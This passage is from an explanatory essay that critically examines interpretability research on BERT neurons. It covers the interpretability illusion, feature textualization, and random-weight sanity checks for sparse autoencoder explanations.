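In the example, songs are a local concept because sentences about them are no more common halfway along the arrow than at its start. Songs would be a dataset-level concept if the share of sentences about them rose steadily along the arrow among Quora questions but not in novels, and a global concept if it rose steadily in every dataset.

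The top ten sentences aren't enough to distinguish these cases, because each case can put similar sentences at the end of the arrow. A global concept can also go unnoticed in the top ten. If a neuron combines ten such concepts, its top ten might contain one sentence for each and show no pattern.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes: the collections occupy different regions of BERT's space, sentences close together anywhere in that space resemble each other, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

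### Whether the collections lie apart

The first evidence that the collections occupy separate regions was a UMAP map on which each formed its own cluster. Because UMAP can exaggerate such separation, Bolukbasi and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's collection from its full 768-dimensional vector. It separated most of the collections easily. With so many sentences, a linear classifier could not have done this if the labels were random, so the collections do differ in BERT's space, though this doesn't show that there are gaps between them.

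The researchers also took the map's coherent clusters as a sign that the start marker's vector represents sentences well. The classifier does little to support that claim, since it could, for example, identify Quora's questions by their grammar alone.

They add that the top sentences from different collections have similar activations. But when they compared the range of each neuron's top ten activations for every pair of collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. A neuron could therefore respond strongly to dates but not to songs, and the song questions could just be the closest match in the Quora collection. Comparing sentences with equal activations would be a fairer test of whether the neuron's meaning changes.

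### Neighbours, outliers and annotators

To test whether the patterns come from clusters of similar sentences, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed two sets of dot products for each top sentence. One was with its ten nearest neighbours in the full space, and the other was with the rest of the top ten. If the top ten come from a single neighbourhood, the two sets should look alike. They made a histogram of each set and measured the overlap with a locality score. If bar $k$ has height $a_k$ in one histogram and $b_k$ in the other, the score is

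$$\frac{\sum_k\min(a_k,b_k)}{\sum_k\max(a_k,b_k)}.$$

The score is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms with no overlap. It averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without one (p = 0.0004). Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come mainly from local geometry.

"Primarily" is too strong. The difference supports the claim that locality contributes to the patterns, but an overlap of 0.026 is tiny. The scores may be low because each histogram contains few values, in which case they can't be used to measure how much of a pattern is local. The comparison group is also unclear. In the random Wikipedia sample, both annotators found a pattern for every neuron and every random direction, yet the locality results include an average for directions without a pattern in that sample.

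A few unusual sentences appear in the top ten lists of many neurons. The lists for all 768 neurons have 7,680 places, but only 4,551 different Quora questions fill them. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is in 56 of the lists. The 1% of questions that lie farthest from the others fill 48% of the places.

We would expect this in a high-dimensional space. If activations are roughly normally distributed, a typical question enters a neuron's top ten out of 164,246 only when its activation is about 3.8 standard deviations above average. A question 1.5 times as far from the centre has activations that vary 1.5 times as much, so it only has to be about 2.6 of its own standard deviations above average. That makes it roughly 85 times as likely to enter the top ten, whatever the neuron represents. But outliers can't be the whole explanation, because Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the illusion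 persisted after they removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions. At least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. The results count the two as agreeing whenever both found a pattern, even if they found different ones. The random sets are therefore needed to show how often people find a pattern in sentences chosen at random.

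### Words that become steadily more or less frequent

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested for global concepts using all the sentences and no annotators. They divided each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often a token occurred in each group. They called a trend monotonic if the count rose at every step from the lowest group to the highest, or fell at every step. They did this for every neuron and the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in each collection.

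Five random numbers are in rising or falling order with a probability of $2/5!$, or 1.7%. The observed shares were much higher in each collection, but fell quickly when the trend had to be monotonic in several collections at once:

| Collections | Neuron–token pairs with a monotonic trend in all of them |
|---|---|
| Novels | 27.0% |
| Question-answering passages | 22.7% |
| Wikipedia sample | 29.6% |
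| Quora | 27.8% |
| Novels and question-answering passages | 7.4% |
| Other combinations of two | 7.7% to 10.9% |
| Combinations of three | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

The 1.9% for all four collections is far above chance. The 1.7% is the probability of a random monotonic trend in one collection, and the probability of random monotonic trends in all four is about one in 13 million. A more demanding comparison assumes that the trends within each collection are real but unrelated to those in the others. Multiplying the four collections' shares then gives 0.5%, and the observed figure is nearly four times as high. This is evidence that some directions have the same effect across all four collections, as a global concept should.

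A trend can also reverse from one collection to another. For novels and question-answering passages, 7.4% of all pairs had a trend in both collections, but the token rose in both or fell in both for only 5.9%, so about a fifth of the pairs with two trends had opposite ones. For the two collections drawn from Wikipedia, 10.9% of pairs had a trend in both, and 10.7% had it in the same direction. A neuron's relation to a word thus carries over much better between similar texts, as we would expect of dataset-level concepts.

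It's less clear that the trends reflect concepts. The double quotation mark had monotonic trends in all four collections for 125 neurons, the most of any token, followed by "can" (120), "is" (99) and "are" (98). If a neuron's activation rises with sentence length, the counts of many common words will rise with its activation too, and Bolukbasi and colleagues don't describe correcting for length. The published table also covers only neurons, so it doesn't show whether random directions would have as many trends.

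### Describing a neuron without a dataset

If the choice of text causes the illusion, one could try to avoid using text. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) constructed an artificial input for each neuron. They started with random numbers in place of a word and adjusted them by gradient ascent to maximize the neuron's activation. This input could be any mixture of BERT's 30,522 tokens. They then looked for the real words closest to it.

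Across 924 neurons from all 12 layers of BERT-base, the artificial inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the real word that activated each neuron most produced an average of 1.3. The average cosine similarity between an artificial input and its nearest word was 0.124, whereas "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of neurons, the word nearest the artificial input wasn't the word that activated the neuron most.

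Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't encode words. Comparing their similarities with those of random vectors would have been a useful control. If word vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the nearest of 30,522 words to a random vector in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. The average similarity of 0.124 is below this, so it is no evidence of any relation to words, which strengthens their conclusion.

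The 3% is harder to interpret. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that gradient ascent can find inputs that exploit quirks of the network and are unlike anything it ever processes. Such an input shows how far the activation can go but may reveal little about what the neuron does with real sentences. Baeumel and colleagues also tested one word at a time, so a neuron that responds to a phrase or a type of sentence would look meaningless.

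Large groups of neurons did better. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues chose the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and constructed an input that maximised their average activation. With groups of 10, the word nearest to this input was never the original one. With groups of 250 it was the original in 67% of cases, and with 450 in 65%. The researchers suggest that BERT may encode words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons.

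The result could occur without such clusters. A group's average activation is a projection onto one direction, and selecting the neurons that a word activates most makes that direction resemble the word's vector. For a vector of 768 independent, normally distributed numbers, the cosine with the direction that averages its 10 highest coordinates is about 0.29. It rises to 0.63 for the 250 highest and drops to 0.51 for the 450 highest. Medium-sized groups could therefore work best even if the information about each word is spread over all the neurons.

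### More varied text

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which describes an automatic method for explaining neurons, states that the method's examples can reveal only concepts in the dataset, and cites the illusion as a reason to use varied text. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites evidence that explanations based only on the highest activations are easy to manipulate, and proposes explaining a neuron's whole range of activations.

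Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that their study of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of left-to-right models, may avoid the illusion. They took their text from The Pile, which mixes books, code, academic writing and other sources. Each of 50 sets of top examples came from at least two of these sources, and most came from four or more.

Even in a varied dataset, one source can produce the highest activations and fill the top of the list, making the mixture no better than a single collection. It is therefore important to check where the top examples come from, as Neo and colleagues did. They acknowledge that the illusion could still occur for neurons that reach their maximum only in one kind of text.

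Their choice of neurons is a better safeguard. They studied "next-token neurons", whose output weights closely match the vector of one token, so activating the neuron makes the model more likely to predict that token. A neuron linked to "as" has this effect whatever text people use to study it. These neurons also belong to the small network inside each layer, where a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. Training is therefore more likely to give individual neurons a role there than in the output vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined.

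### Random controls for newer methods

Because single neurons are hard to interpret, many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to look for more meaningful directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions $d_j$ and rebuilds each of a model's vectors from just a few of them:

$$x\approx\sum_j z_jd_j,$$

where most of the weights $z_j$ are zero. Each item on the list is called a latent. To find out what a latent represents, researchers usually show a language model the text that activates it most and ask for a description, which repeats the step that went wrong with neuron 221. A second prompt then tests whether the description predicts where the latent is active.

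In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this procedure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The descriptions often predicted the latents of the random models about as well as those of the trained ones. The gap was narrow for large models and wider for small ones.

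A random network can produce latents that are easy to describe because it still gives each token a consistent vector. For example, a latent can respond to the word "trainers" without the network having learned anything about trainers. Heap and colleagues tested this with another control that gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The trained models did differ in how specific their latents were. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy

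$$-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

is 0 for a latent that responds to one token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, and some latents with high entropy still had accurate descriptions. The latents of random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models, only that a high average score isn't evidence of learned concepts.

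*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example with BERT. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed signs of social judgement in a dead salmon. The paper reports that when 300 sentences from film reviews are run through a BERT with random weights, some principal components correlate with whether a review is positive. A simple probe also predicts the sentiment better than chance.

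The correlations are an easy case, as the paper says, because about 5% of such tests succeed by chance, and a standard correction for the number of tests would remove these chance results. The probe is a harder case because words such as "excellent" have their own vectors even in a random network, so a probe can learn which of them occur in positive reviews. The right baseline is therefore the random network's score rather than 50%. The paper also recommends randomly rotating a model's vectors as a control. A rotation preserves all distances and angles but replaces every neuron with a random direction, so it serves the same purpose as the random directions in Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment.

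Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. In their most successful control, each direction $d_j$ started at random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. On vectors from Gemma-2-2B, a newer language model, the control's descriptions scored 0.87 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. The control also scored close to the trained autoencoder at rebuilding the vectors (0.79 against 0.85) and changing single facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

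This control is only partly random. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting position can have a component of length 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to that position. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's vectors, a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction would be almost 29 standard deviations above chance, so training can move the vectors far enough to find such directions. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the autoencoder could still learn when to use each one. It explained only 58% of the variance in the vectors, compared with 85% after full training, and scored around 0.6 on changing facts.

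In another control, Korznikov and colleagues set the weights that determine when each latent is active to random values and kept them fixed. About 30% of the latents still had descriptions that scored above 0.7. So random weights can produce a fair number of interpretable latents, but training improves on them. They present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders in general.

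A model's design can make its individual neurons easier to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a description score of 0.866 for the neurons of a model in which only a few can be active at once. Guessing would score 0.5, and neurons in comparable ordinary models scored between 0.565 and 0.667. The 0.667 came from an ordinary model of the same width as the sparse one, so the improvement comes from sparsity rather than from having more neurons. Scoring random directions in the sparse model would show whether its neurons are easier to interpret than other directions. The neurons in BERT-base's last layer did not appear to be.
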